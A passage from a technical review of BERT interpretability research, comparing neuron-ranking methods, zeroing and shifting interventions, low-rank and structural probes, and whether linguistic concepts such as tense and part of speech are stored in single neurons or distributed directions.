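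Probeless is fast because it only requires averaging and sorting. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) adopted it for this reason, and because a probe's weaknesses can't distort the ranking. But the score ignores how widely a neuron's values vary. A neuron whose mean values for singular and plural nouns differ by 0.5 gets the same score whether its values typically stray from those means by 0.1 or by 10, although in the second case its value barely helps predict whether a noun is plural. Probeless also scores each neuron separately, so it can fill the top of the list with neurons that duplicate one another.

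### Exchanging the probes

Antverg and Belinkov tested seven rankings, which were three rankings in both original and reverse order and one random order. They paired each with both a linear and a Gaussian probe and fitted the probe to only the top k neurons, for k up to 150, so neither probe received zeros in place of the missing neurons.

If accuracy measured the quality of a ranking, a probe with well-chosen neurons should always beat a probe with badly chosen ones. This happened in almost half of the configurations. Both probes did best with the original rankings, worse with random neurons and worst with the reversed rankings.

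In the other configurations, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some, once the Gaussian probe had enough neurons, it was more accurate with random or reverse-ranked neurons than the linear probe was with its own top-ranked ones. In others, the linear probe was more accurate with random or reverse-ranked neurons than the Gaussian probe was with its own top-ranked ones. The Gaussian probe's accuracy in these cases sometimes fell as neurons were added, and could end up below that of always guessing the most common label.

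Memorisation explains part of the Gaussian probe's success. Beyond a certain number of neurons, its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every configuration. With badly chosen neurons, it outperformed the linear probe in most part-of-speech configurations, where many of the words are pronouns, determiners and other function words that a probe can learn one by one. It failed because it assumes that values are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for some attributes.

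Comparing the rankings themselves requires using the same probe for each. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it had few neurons, and better with its own when it had many. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both. Both probes did significantly better with any of the three rankings than with random neurons, and significantly better with random neurons than with a reversed ranking. The rankings therefore do distinguish more informative neurons from less informative ones, but that would also be true if the neuron axes were arbitrary.

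### Zeroing neurons and shifting them

To test whether multilingual BERT uses the top-ranked neurons, Antverg and Belinkov ran sentences through the model up to a chosen layer and changed the top k neurons of every word that had the attribute. The remaining layers then processed the altered hidden states and produced a word at each position. The researchers ran this test in English, Spanish and French, for which they had software to identify each output word's lemma (dictionary form) and grammatical label.

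They did not mask any words, so the model's task was to reproduce the words in its input. A successful intervention on tense would turn "makes" into "made", while "prepared" would be a failure because the lemma is wrong. They measured the share of words the model got wrong (the error rate) and the share of all words for which it produced the right lemma with the wrong value of the attribute. A large difference between the two means the intervention also damaged other information.

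They first set the chosen neurons to zero, which had surprisingly little effect. In most configurations they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When the model made errors, few of its outputs had the right lemma. It tended to produce common words such as "and" or "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons zeroed it often produced meaningless punctuation. The three rankings gave similar results, and in some configurations zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing those at the top.

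They then tried shifting the neurons instead. To change a word from label z to label z′, they replaced the value of each chosen neuron with

hⱼ + αⱼ (qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z)).

With αⱼ = 1, the neuron moves by the gap between the two class means. Antverg and Belinkov gave the top-ranked neuron the largest coefficient, β, and lowered the coefficient down the ranking to zero for the last neuron. They tried values of β from 1 to 12 and chose 8, because lower values changed the attribute too rarely and higher ones caused more unrelated errors. The top-ranked neurons therefore move well past the mean of the other class, to values that may be rare in normal text.

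Shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking for Spanish gender in layer 2 gave an error rate of 49%. For 37% of words, the model produced the right lemma with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons gave an error rate of 1% and changed no word's gender.

As they shifted more neurons, the share of words with the right lemma and the wrong value rose and then levelled off. The table shows where this share levelled off in six of the 24 configurations, with the number of neurons shifted at that point in brackets.

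| Attribute and layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number, layer 2 | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| French number, layer 12 | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

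Probeless had the highest share in 19 of the 24 configurations, often with the fewest neurons. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best for small sets of neurons in the probing tests, usually came last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read overlaps with, but is not the same as, the information the model uses.

They repeated the test on other models. In the English-only BERT-base, shifting 20 Probeless neurons in layer 2 changed the tense of 47% of words. Grammatical number was much harder to change. Shifting 40 neurons in layer 2 changed it in 9% of words, and shifting 90 in layer 12 changed it in 22%. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking was about as good as Probeless overall and far better for English tense in layer 7 (34% against 9%).

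Probeless has a built-in advantage in this test, though. It ranks neurons by the gap between class means, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the same gap. For an attribute with two values, the top 50 Probeless neurons are therefore the 50 with the largest gaps. A neuron whose two means are close together would hardly move, even if it were important to the model. Probeless also produced the highest overall error rates, as one would expect if its shifts were simply larger. A fairer comparison would scale the shifts to the same total length for every ranking.

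The same problem affects the reversed rankings. Shifting neurons from the bottom of a ranking had no effect on the output. In the Probeless ranking, however, these neurons have almost equal means, so the intervention barely changes them, and the lack of effect is little evidence that the model doesn't use them for the attribute.

### Why shifting a few neurons can change a distributed concept

Changing a word's gender by shifting 50 neurons does not show that gender is stored in those 50 neurons. The shift adds a vector to the hidden state. This vector is the difference between the class means, rescaled, with all but 50 of its entries set to zero. The full direction may have weight on all 768 neurons, and the truncated vector still points partly along it.

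A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose BERT reads gender from a weighted sum w·h, where the weights have length 1 (their squares add up to 1). The average masculine word lies at w and the average feminine word at −w, so the sum is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Let s be the chosen neurons' share of the squared weights. For an average masculine word,

- setting the chosen neurons to zero changes the sum from 1 to 1 − s;
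- shifting them by α times the difference between the class means changes it from 1 to 1 − 2αs.

BERT processes the word as feminine if the sum is negative. The table gives the results of these formulas for the 50 neurons with the largest weights, using the same α for all 50.

| Where gender lies | s | Sum after zeroing | Sum after shift, α = 1 | Sum after shift, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all 768 neurons | 0.065 | 0.93 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
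| A direction drawn at random | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −4.3 |
| Only on the 50 neurons | 1 | 0 | −1 | −15 |

In a random direction, the 50 largest weights make up about a third of the sum of squared weights. Zeroing those neurons leaves the word clearly masculine, while shifting them with α = 8 makes it strongly feminine. Even when the weight is spread evenly, the same shift is just enough to change the gender. In the actual experiment, α decreases for lower-ranked neurons, so the shifts would be smaller than in the table. For a random direction, however, an α of only about 1.5 is enough to bring the sum to zero.

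A successful shift is therefore no evidence for neurons over directions. The failure of zeroing is more informative. Zeroing the 50 neurons would remove gender if it were stored only there, but Antverg and Belinkov found almost no effect, which fits a distributed or redundant encoding better. This result isn't conclusive, because the model might recover a word's gender from other information about the word in the remaining neurons.

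Antverg and Belinkov do see a reason to look at individual neurons. When they shifted too many, unrelated errors increased but the attribute did not change more often. They therefore suggest that earlier work, which shifted the whole hidden state by the same multiple, might have done better by shifting only selected neurons. This is good practical advice, but leaving out the smallest entries of a direction could reduce side effects in any set of axes. Showing that the neurons are special would again require a comparison with rotated axes. Shifting along the 50 rotated axes with the largest gaps, by the same total length, would have to work less well than shifting neurons.

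Removing and replacing information also have different effects in BERT-base. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* used a probe to select 53 to 92 neurons for telling AI-written from human-written text. It then replaced their values in human texts with values from an AI-written text. A second probe, which reads all 9,216 neurons of the CLS states, reclassified 1% to 8% of the human texts as AI-written, 10 to 16 times as many as with random sets of neurons of the same size.

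Replacing the same neurons with their average values lowered the second probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for texts from five of the six AI generators, and by about one point for the sixth. The paper describes the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase". However, both tests measure a probe's predictions, so the results concern the information in BERT's neurons, not what BERT uses to predict words.

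### Neurons shared between languages

Probeless picked many of the same neurons for the same attribute in different languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, its top 100 neurons for number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common. Two random sets of 100 would share about 13 (100 × 100 / 768). The linear ranking gave less overlap between languages, and the Gaussian ranking almost none.

These 70 neurons look like number neurons that serve both languages, but a direction shared by the two languages would produce the same overlap. This is because, for an attribute with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by the absolute size of their entries in one vector, the difference between the class means. A shared direction could also explain the overlap between the languages that Stańczak and colleagues compared.

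The Spanish and French vectors don't have to match exactly for the two languages to share most of their top neurons. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures their similarity, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If their weights are normally distributed across the neurons, a cosine of a little over 0.9 is enough for the two languages to share about 70 of their top 100 neurons.

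In every configuration, the top 100 neurons of the three rankings also had more in common than the 1.7 neurons expected from random rankings. The linear ranking and Probeless usually overlapped the most. The overlap among all three makes it unlikely that the rankings are just artifacts of one method, but they should also agree if each method is finding the largest entries of the same direction.

### Later comparisons of ranking methods

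Judging which ranking is best is hard because nobody knows which neurons are the right ones. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods by how much they agreed with one another. They used BERT-base, RoBERTa and XLM-R, with labels for parts of speech, phrase chunks and semantic categories. For each label, they looked for neurons that separate words with that label from an equal number of words without it.

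Fan and colleagues first showed why they didn't want to rely on probe accuracy. For parts of speech in BERT, new probes on 30 random neurons from a layer averaged 81% accuracy, and probes on 100 random neurons averaged 92%. The 100 neurons ranked highest by Probeless gave 96%, four points more. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would score 50%, and random neurons gave most of the possible improvement over that. This would be expected if information about each part of speech is spread widely, although Fan and colleagues attribute it to the probe's capacity to memorise.

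Three of the six methods use a linear probe and differ only in whether they penalize the absolute values of its weights, their squares, or both. The others are the Gaussian ranking, Probeless, and IoU (intersection over union). IoU takes the words on which a neuron's value is above a threshold and measures how well they match the words that have the label.

To score a method, Fan and colleagues combined the other methods' rankings into one, giving more credit to neurons near the top. They then divided the number of neurons in both the method's top set and the combined top set by the number in either set. The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over top sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

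| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.497 | 0.550 | 0.515 |
| Linear probe, both penalties | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.391 |
| Linear probe, absolute penalty | 0.496 | 0.545 | 0.395 |
| Linear probe, squared penalty | 0.332 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| IoU | 0.343 | 0.380 | 0.348 |
| Gaussian | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.183 |
| Random order | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

Probeless was the most consistent method across the three models. In BERT, its advantage was mainly in the last layer, where the two probes with an absolute penalty agreed much less with the other methods. Fan and colleagues think this is because neurons in the last layer are highly correlated, which makes it harder to single out a few. The Gaussian ranking agreed least with the rest, which is consistent with its poor results when Antverg and Belinkov shifted its neurons.

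Fan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between methods is an imperfect measure of quality, because several similar methods can form a "lobby" and rank above a different but better one. They argue that this did not happen here, because Probeless and the linear probes work differently. But some agreement between them is built in, because a linear probe with a strong enough absolute penalty first gives weight to the neuron with the largest gap between class means, which is also the top neuron in Probeless.

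Interventions give a more direct comparison. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, zeroed the top 30% of hidden-state neurons for one emotion at a time in GPT-2 and a Llama model, which both predict text from left to right. In GPT-2, zeroing the neurons with the largest probe weights lowered accuracy on the target emotion by 5 points. Zeroing those ranked highest by Probeless lowered it by 52 points, and zeroing those with the largest activations lowered it by 74. This supports the distinction between information that a probe can read and information that a model uses. But zeroing the neurons with the largest activations also changes the hidden state the most, so this ranking has an advantage similar to the one Probeless has when the intervention is a shift.

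Side effects varied between models too. In GPT-2, zeroing the Probeless neurons lowered accuracy on the other emotions by 9 points. In Llama, it lowered accuracy by 75 points on both the target emotion and the others, so these neurons weren't specific to the target.

Haider and colleagues also tested versions of BERT that had been fine-tuned to classify texts. They zeroed half of the neurons in the CLS token's hidden state, choosing those with the largest activations for one class. Accuracy on that class fell by 27 points for news topics, 29 for emotions and only 3 for encyclopedia categories. In GPT-2, removing half of the neurons lowered accuracy by 74 to 87 points on the same three tasks. The probability BERT assigned to the target class fell more than its accuracy did, by 59 to 79 points. The removed neurons clearly contributed to the classification, but the remaining half often contained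 enough information to get the answer right.

Other methods start from the model's output instead of a linguistic label. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) compares gradient-based methods on several models, including BERT. These methods estimate how much the output changes when a unit's value changes slightly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scoring methods by keeping or removing small groups of units, and its results favour combining a unit's activation with the prediction's sensitivity to it. Such scores are better suited to finding units that affect a particular prediction. But a unit can affect the prediction of "made" for reasons unrelated to tense, so finding a tense neuron would still require checking which aspect of the output changes.

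## Low-rank probes and the directions they find

A low-rank probe can use all 768 neurons of a BERT-base hidden state, but only by combining them into a few weighted sums, each of which corresponds to a direction. Researchers count how many directions the probe needs, whereas ranking studies count neurons. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) made both counts on the same layers. A part-of-speech probe needed at most ten directions but more than half of a layer's neurons, so Hernandez and Andreas concluded that BERT's encoding is distributed.

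This seems to contradict the finding by Durrani and colleagues that 400 of 9,984 neurons are enough to predict part of speech, mostly because the two studies differ in almost every design choice.

### Finding the smallest subspace

Hernandez and Andreas multiplied the hidden state h by a matrix Π with d rows and 768 columns, and gave the probe only the resulting d numbers, Πh. Each row of Π is a direction. They trained Π and the probe together for every d from 1 to 32, then for 64, 128 and so on, and recorded the smallest d that gave an accuracy within five percentage points of the best.

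Their probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can memorise more than a linear probe can. They chose it to find out whether a subspace contains any information about a label, however complicated the form. The limit on d restricts how many directions the probe can use, but not what it does with them. In an appendix, they tried linear probes with the same number of directions. For part of speech in BERT, these came within one point of the neural network in every layer.

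They tested three tasks. The first was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The other two used dependency parses, which link each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", the head of "dog" is "barked", and the link is labeled "subject". The second task was to pick the right label, out of 45, for two words already known to be linked, and the third was to find a word's head. Each task had a control version with random labels, like those of Hewitt and Liang.

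The table gives the smallest number of directions for each BERT layer, with the probe's accuracy in brackets. Layer 0 is the output of the embedding layer.

| Layer | Part of speech | Part of speech, random labels | Dependency labels | Finding the head | Finding the head, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (81%) | 26 (77%) | 6 (83%) | 13 (60%) | 7 (80%) |
| 1 | 5 (84%) | 128 (80%) | 6 (88%) | 17 (71%) | 9 (80%) |
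| 4 | 6 (88%) | 128 (80%) | 5 (90%) | 13 (77%) | 10 (79%) |
| 8 | 7 (88%) | 256 (75%) | 5 (90%) | 13 (81%) | 12 (71%) |
| 12 | 10 (85%) | 256 (68%) | 6 (88%) | 20 (76%) | 11 (65%) |

Random part-of-speech tags needed many more directions than the real ones. Learning random tags means telling individual words apart, which takes much more of the hidden state than telling nouns from verbs. The real tags therefore need few directions because of how BERT represents parts of speech, not because its hidden states have few dimensions in general. The counts for random tags are rough, since a count of 256 directions only means that 128 were too few.

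Finding the head shows the opposite pattern, with the random version needing fewer directions than the real one in every layer. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that the random version was too easy because it had only three labels. Whatever the reason, the low number of directions for this task can't be taken as a special property of syntax.

The number of directions also depends on training. In a BERT with random weights, the probe needed 14 directions instead of five to identify part of speech in layer 1, and it was considerably less accurate.

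The five-point tolerance makes all these subspaces smaller. If a group of rare tags makes up less than 5% of the words, a probe can mislabel all of them and stay within the tolerance. The four to ten directions are therefore enough for the most common distinctions, but not necessarily for all 45 tags.

Hernandez and Andreas also looked for smaller subspaces inside the part-of-speech subspace. They projected the hidden states onto it and measured how many of its dimensions a probe needs to distinguish kinds of noun or kinds of verb. In some layers, the probe needed about half the dimensions. In layers 0, 1 and 4 of BERT, however, they found no smaller subspace for nouns.

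### A subspace for syntax trees

A similar probe finds a subspace for the structure of a whole sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) measured the distance between two words in a dependency parse by counting the links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "chef" and "was" are only one link apart, although five words separate them.

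The structural probe is a matrix B with k rows and 768 columns. Training adjusts B so that, for the hidden states of any two words in a sentence,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between word i and word j.

To recover the tree, Hewitt and Manning linked the words using the shortest predicted distances. With layer 7 of BERT-base, this recovered 79.8% of the correct links, ignoring their direction. Linking each word to the next one recovered 48.9%. A probe on word embeddings that had passed through an untrained network recovered 59.8%, so the probe can't learn to parse from just any vectors that reflect the context.

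Increasing the structural probe's rank k beyond 64 or 128 brought no further improvement. Hernandez and Andreas needed only 13 to 20 directions to find a word's head, but the structural probe's task is harder because it must reproduce the distance between every pair of words, using a fixed formula instead of a neural network.

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the space spanned by the rows of B the "syntactic subspace". Only the subspace as a whole has a meaning here, so individual rows can't be matched to aspects of syntax. Rotating the k output numbers gives a different B but leaves every distance, and therefore every tree, unchanged. The formula may miss something, since *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) reports that a non-linear version of the probe, based on radial basis functions, works better on BERT.

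### Removing three or four directions

A probe can read a subspace even if BERT does not use it. To test whether BERT does, Hernandez and Andreas removed small subspaces from BERT's final hidden state and looked at the words it then predicted.

They first found the smallest subspaces that distinguish the kinds of verb from one another (three dimensions, which they call verbspace) and the kinds of noun (four dimensions, nounspace). To remove a subspace, they replaced the hidden state h with

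h − UUᵀh,

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. This sets the hidden state's component in the subspace to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone.

The test sentences came from a set designed to make subject-verb agreement difficult. In "The author that the senators hurt is okay", "is" has to agree with "author" even though "senators" is closer. Hernandez and Andreas masked either the subject or the main verb, removed one of the subspaces from the mask's hidden state, and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong forms.

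Removing nounspace reduced BERT's preference for "author" over "authors" but had little effect on its choice between "is" and "are". Removing verbspace affected the verb choice but had little effect on the noun choice. General damage to the hidden state would have affected both choices, so each removal serves as a control for the other.

BERT also continued to predict the right part of speech. The total probability of nouns in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 without nounspace, and that of verbs in the verb position from 0.54 to 0.50 without verbspace.

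For comparison, Hernandez and Andreas tried iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. Removing all the linear information about kinds of verb in this way caused more damage, lowering the probability BERT gave to verbs in the verb position from 0.54 to 0.38.

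Removing three or four directions out of 768 was enough to weaken agreement here, whereas Antverg and Belinkov could zero 200 to 300 neurons in layer 12 of multilingual BERT without making it reproduce more words wrongly. The tests used different models, and one counts wrong words while the other measures shifts in probability. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if grammatical number lies along directions that cut across many neurons, because removing such a direction eliminates its signal, while zeroing some of the neurons leaves most of it.

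This evidence has two limits. The intervention comes after the last layer, when the only remaining step is turning the hidden state into word probabilities, so it shows that this step depends on the removed directions, but not that earlier layers do. It also shows that a small subspace matters, but not whether that subspace is spread across many neurons or confined to a few. If verbspace consisted of exactly three neurons, removing it would be the same as zeroing those neurons, so a separate test is needed to tell the two cases apart.

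### Restricting the probe to neurons

For that test, Hernandez and Andreas trained a probe with ten directions on each layer, for part of speech and for dependency labels. They then froze the probe and zeroed the neurons one at a time. At each step, they tried zeroing each remaining neuron, then permanently zeroed the one whose removal reduced accuracy least.

Zeroing all 768 neurons in this way takes 295,296 trials (768 + 767 + … + 1). Training a new probe for each trial would have been impractical, so it was reasonable to freeze the probe, but freezing it has a large effect on the result.

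For part of speech, the probes could be limited to 512 neurons in each layer without a significant loss of accuracy. For dependency labels, accuracy in some layers began to fall as soon as neurons were removed. To stay within five points of the best accuracy, the probes needed more than half of the neurons, but at most ten directions when these were not restricted to single neurons. In layers 0, 1 and 4, accuracy on both tasks stayed above 70% until about a third of the neurons were left. It fell faster in layers 8 and 12.

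Hernandez and Andreas suggest that information about parts of speech and dependency labels becomes more distributed as BERT processes it. For part of speech, the fixed size of the probe may also contribute to the difference between layers. Layer 0 needs only four directions to come within five points of its best accuracy, so a probe with ten has spare directions, while layer 12 needs all ten. Probe size doesn't explain the difference for dependency labels, which need five or six directions in every layer.

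They interpret the results as a sign that the subspaces are local to a subset of neurons, though a much larger one than one would expect from the number of dimensions. But being able to drop a third of the neurons is weak evidence even for that. In a random direction, the 256 smallest of the 768 weights contribute about 2% of the sum of squared weights. For ten random directions together, the 256 neurons with the least weight contribute about 19%. A probe could therefore drop a third of its inputs with little loss of performance even if the neuron axes were arbitrary.

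The test is evidence against the idea that a few dozen neurons carry part of speech and the rest contain nothing about it. If that were true, the probe would have gained nothing from the other neurons, and zeroing them would have done no harm. But the test doesn't rule out a small set of neurons that is enough on its own. Hernandez and Andreas note that their greedy search may have missed smaller sets, and describe their counts as an upper bound.

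### Four hundred neurons or five hundred

Much of the apparent contradiction with Durrani and colleagues comes from taking percentages of different totals. Four hundred neurons are 4% of those in all 13 hidden states combined, while 512 are 67% of those in a single hidden state. The actual counts for part of speech are close, at 400 neurons in one result and between 385 and 512 in the other. The larger disagreement is with Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, who also worked on a single layer and found that about 35 neurons carry a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property. The table compares the three designs.

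| | Hernandez and Andreas | Durrani and colleagues | Torroba Hennigen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons to choose from | 768 (one layer) | 9,984 (all 13 hidden states) | 768 (final layer, multilingual BERT) |
| Labels | 45 parts of speech | 44 parts of speech | Values of one property, such as tense |
| Starting point | Probe with ten directions, weights on all neurons | Linear probe with absolute and squared penalties | Normal distribution fitted to all neurons |
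| Choice of neurons | Drop the least useful, one by one | Add those with the largest weights | Add the most useful, one by one |
| Probe for the chosen neurons | Frozen, with zeros for the rest | Trained again | Recalculated for each set |
| Stopping point | 5 points below the best accuracy | 0.5 points below the full probe | Where further neurons add little |
| Neurons needed | 385 to 512 | 400 | About 35 |

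The accuracy threshold can't explain why Hernandez and Andreas needed so many neurons, because theirs was the most lenient and a stricter one would have required more. The threshold does affect the figure of 400, however. With a threshold of two points, Durrani and colleagues needed only 250 neurons. Dalvi and colleagues, in their study of redundancy, needed 290 to keep 97% of the full accuracy, and *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) reports 500 neurons, with an accuracy of 95.9% against 96.2% for the full set. The count for part of speech is therefore only accurate to within a factor of about two.

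**The number of layers** could account for some of the gap. The smallest set of neurons that reaches a given accuracy can't be larger when chosen from all 13 hidden states than when chosen from one, and it may be smaller. The reduction may be small, though, because BERT's layers repeat much of the same information. Dalvi and colleagues trained probes on single layers and found that, for basic linguistic tasks such as part of speech, as many as 11 of the 13 came within 1% of a probe trained on all the layers. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also found a small set, of 35 neurons, without pooling layers.

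When researchers train a new probe on the chosen neurons, small sets can work well even if the neurons were ranked without a sparsity penalty. Fan and colleagues ranked the neurons of single BERT layers with two linear probes, one with an absolute penalty, which favours a few neurons, and one with a squared penalty, which spreads the weight. They then trained a new probe, without penalties, on the top neurons from each ranking. With 30 neurons, the new probe averaged 93% using the absolute-penalty ranking and 95% using the squared-penalty ranking. With 100, it averaged 96% and 98%. These were yes-or-no decisions about one part of speech at a time, which are easier than choosing among 45 tags.

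Freezing the probe is the most likely cause of the large counts, and the results of Durrani and colleagues suggest how large the effect is. Their frozen probe lost 5.9 points on part of speech when it kept the top 20% of neurons, or about 2,000, which would not have been enough by the standard of Hernandez and Andreas. A new probe using 250 neurons lost only 2.3 points. That is at least an eightfold difference in the number of neurons within the same study, even though the frozen probe had a sparsity penalty. The true effect may be smaller, because a greedy search would probably have found a better set of neurons for the frozen probe than ranking by weight did.

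### How freezing inflates the count

A frozen probe can need many neurons even when very few are sufficient. Suppose neuron A has the value c + n, where c is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. The n is variation unrelated to grammatical number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Ten other neurons all have the value n. A probe that subtracts a tenth of each of them from A gets c, so it is always right.

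If someone zeroes some of the ten copies, the frozen probe still subtracts only a tenth of each remaining copy, so part of n is left over. A new probe can give those copies more weight.

| Neurons kept | Frozen probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| A and all ten copies | 100% | 100% |
| A and five copies | 97.7% | 100% |
| A and four copies | 95.2% | 100% |
| A and one copy | 86.7% | 100% |
| A alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |

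With a tolerance of five points, the frozen probe needs five neurons and the new probe needs two. The count also depends on how the original probe spread its weights. If it had subtracted one copy in full and ignored the other nine, zeroing those nine would have changed nothing, even with the probe frozen. A sparsity penalty pushes the weights toward such a solution. Freezing and dense starting weights therefore raise the count most when they occur together, as they did in Hernandez and Andreas's test.

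BERT has many neurons that nearly duplicate one another. Dalvi and colleagues estimated 85% redundancy by grouping neurons whose values correlate strongly, keeping one at random from each group, and training new classifiers on the neurons they kept. On average across their tasks, these classifiers were as accurate as ones trained on all the neurons. A probe with its weights spread over the groups would presumably have done much worse without retraining.

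Setting neurons to zero also shifts a frozen probe's input if the neurons' average values are not zero. Hernandez and Andreas's neural network receives ten numbers from the bottleneck, and the shift can move those numbers outside their range during training.

### Why a distributed subspace permits small sets

Apart from these differences in method, there is a mathematical reason to expect both results from the same encoding. Suppose a concept takes up two dimensions, so that its part of the hidden state is a·u + b·v, where u and v are fixed directions with weight on all 768 neurons. The values of a and b determine the label. If the hidden state contained nothing else, any two neurons would give two equations,

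h₁ = a·u₁ + b·v₁ and h₂ = a·u₂ + b·v₂,

and a new probe could solve them for a and b, except in the unlikely case that the two equations are multiples of each other. In the same way, almost any ten neurons would be enough for a concept with ten dimensions, however widely it is spread.

Real hidden states also contain a lot of other information, which acts as noise in these equations. Averaging out or subtracting this noise takes more neurons, and some sets of neurons work better than others. The number needed depends on the amount of noise and the number of dimensions, but it can stay far below 768. This fits the results with new probes trained on random neurons. Fan and colleagues' probes, trained on 100 random neurons from a layer of BERT, averaged 92% on yes-or-no decisions about one part of speech at a time.

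So part of speech could lie in a subspace of about ten dimensions spread across all the neurons, and a new probe trained on a few hundred neurons could still match one trained on all of them.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study in this debate has varied the design choices one at a time. Doing so would require little more than the existing methods, applied to the same words and the same 45 tags:

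- Train one probe with an absolute penalty and one with a squared penalty, on a single layer such as layer 8, and rank the neurons by each.
- For every set of top-ranked neurons, measure the accuracy of the frozen probe with zeros for the missing neurons, the frozen probe with their average values instead, and a new probe.
- Repeat both steps on all 13 hidden states joined together, and use the same accuracy threshold throughout.

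If freezing the probe is the main cause, a new probe should need far fewer neurons, whichever penalty produced the ranking. If using average values instead of zeros achieves most of that reduction, the shift in the probe's input is the cause. If it doesn't, duplicated neurons are the better explanation. If the penalty matters, the number of neurons needed should still differ between the two rankings with new probes. If the larger pool matters, new probes should need clearly fewer neurons from 13 hidden states than from one.

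The evidence so far suggests that a new probe on a single layer would need fewer neurons than the 385 to 512 that the frozen probe required. But even if it needed only 50, that would not show that the neurons are special unless the same procedure needed clearly more randomly rotated axes.

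## What single neurons respond to

With ranking studies and low-rank probes, researchers start from a linguistic label and look for the part of the hidden state that predicts it. They can also start from a single neuron and look at which sentences raise or lower its value. Two teams did this with the hidden state of BERT's CLS token and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that neurons are no easier to interpret than random directions, and that a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the text. The other found groups of neurons that each specialise in one linguistic feature, such as tense.

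### A neuron whose meaning changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base and recorded the CLS token's hidden state after the last layer. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora (164,246), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085). They picked neurons at random and looked for a common theme in the ten sentences from each corpus that gave the neuron its highest values.

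Neuron 221 responded most strongly to a different kind of sentence in each corpus. Among the Quora questions, its highest values came from questions about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". Among the Wikipedia passages, they came from sentences that open with a date and describe a historical event. In the novels, they came from sentences in which a character takes something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these corpora would have found a clear pattern that doesn't hold in the other two.

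Bolukbasi and colleagues describe an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron seems to encode one simple concept, but the concept changes when the sentences come from a different dataset. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) lists this work among studies of feed-forward activations, but the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are coordinates of the hidden state.

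### Neurons compared with random directions

To find out how common such patterns are, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for them in sets of ten sentences. Any shared property counted as a pattern, including a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on a neuron, some contained those with the highest values along a random direction, and some were random samples. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus it came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. The last column of the table covers only the sets with a pattern.

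| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

BERT's neurons produced no more patterns than random directions did, and their patterns fit no more of the ten sentences. If the neuron axes matched human concepts better than other axes do, at least one of these measures should have been higher for neurons. The ranking studies did not include this comparison.

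The sample is small, though, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for neurons. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two rows runs from about 23 percentage points in favour of random directions to about 18 in favour of neurons. Annotators found fewer patterns in the novels, but in the other three corpora they agreed on a pattern in almost every set (17 of 19 for neurons and 25 of 27 for random directions), so a yes-or-no count can't show whether the patterns for neurons are any better.

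Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the sample as 25 neurons, but their counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, so 25 seems to be the number of sets. If the annotators judged each neuron on all four corpora, the table covers only about six neurons.

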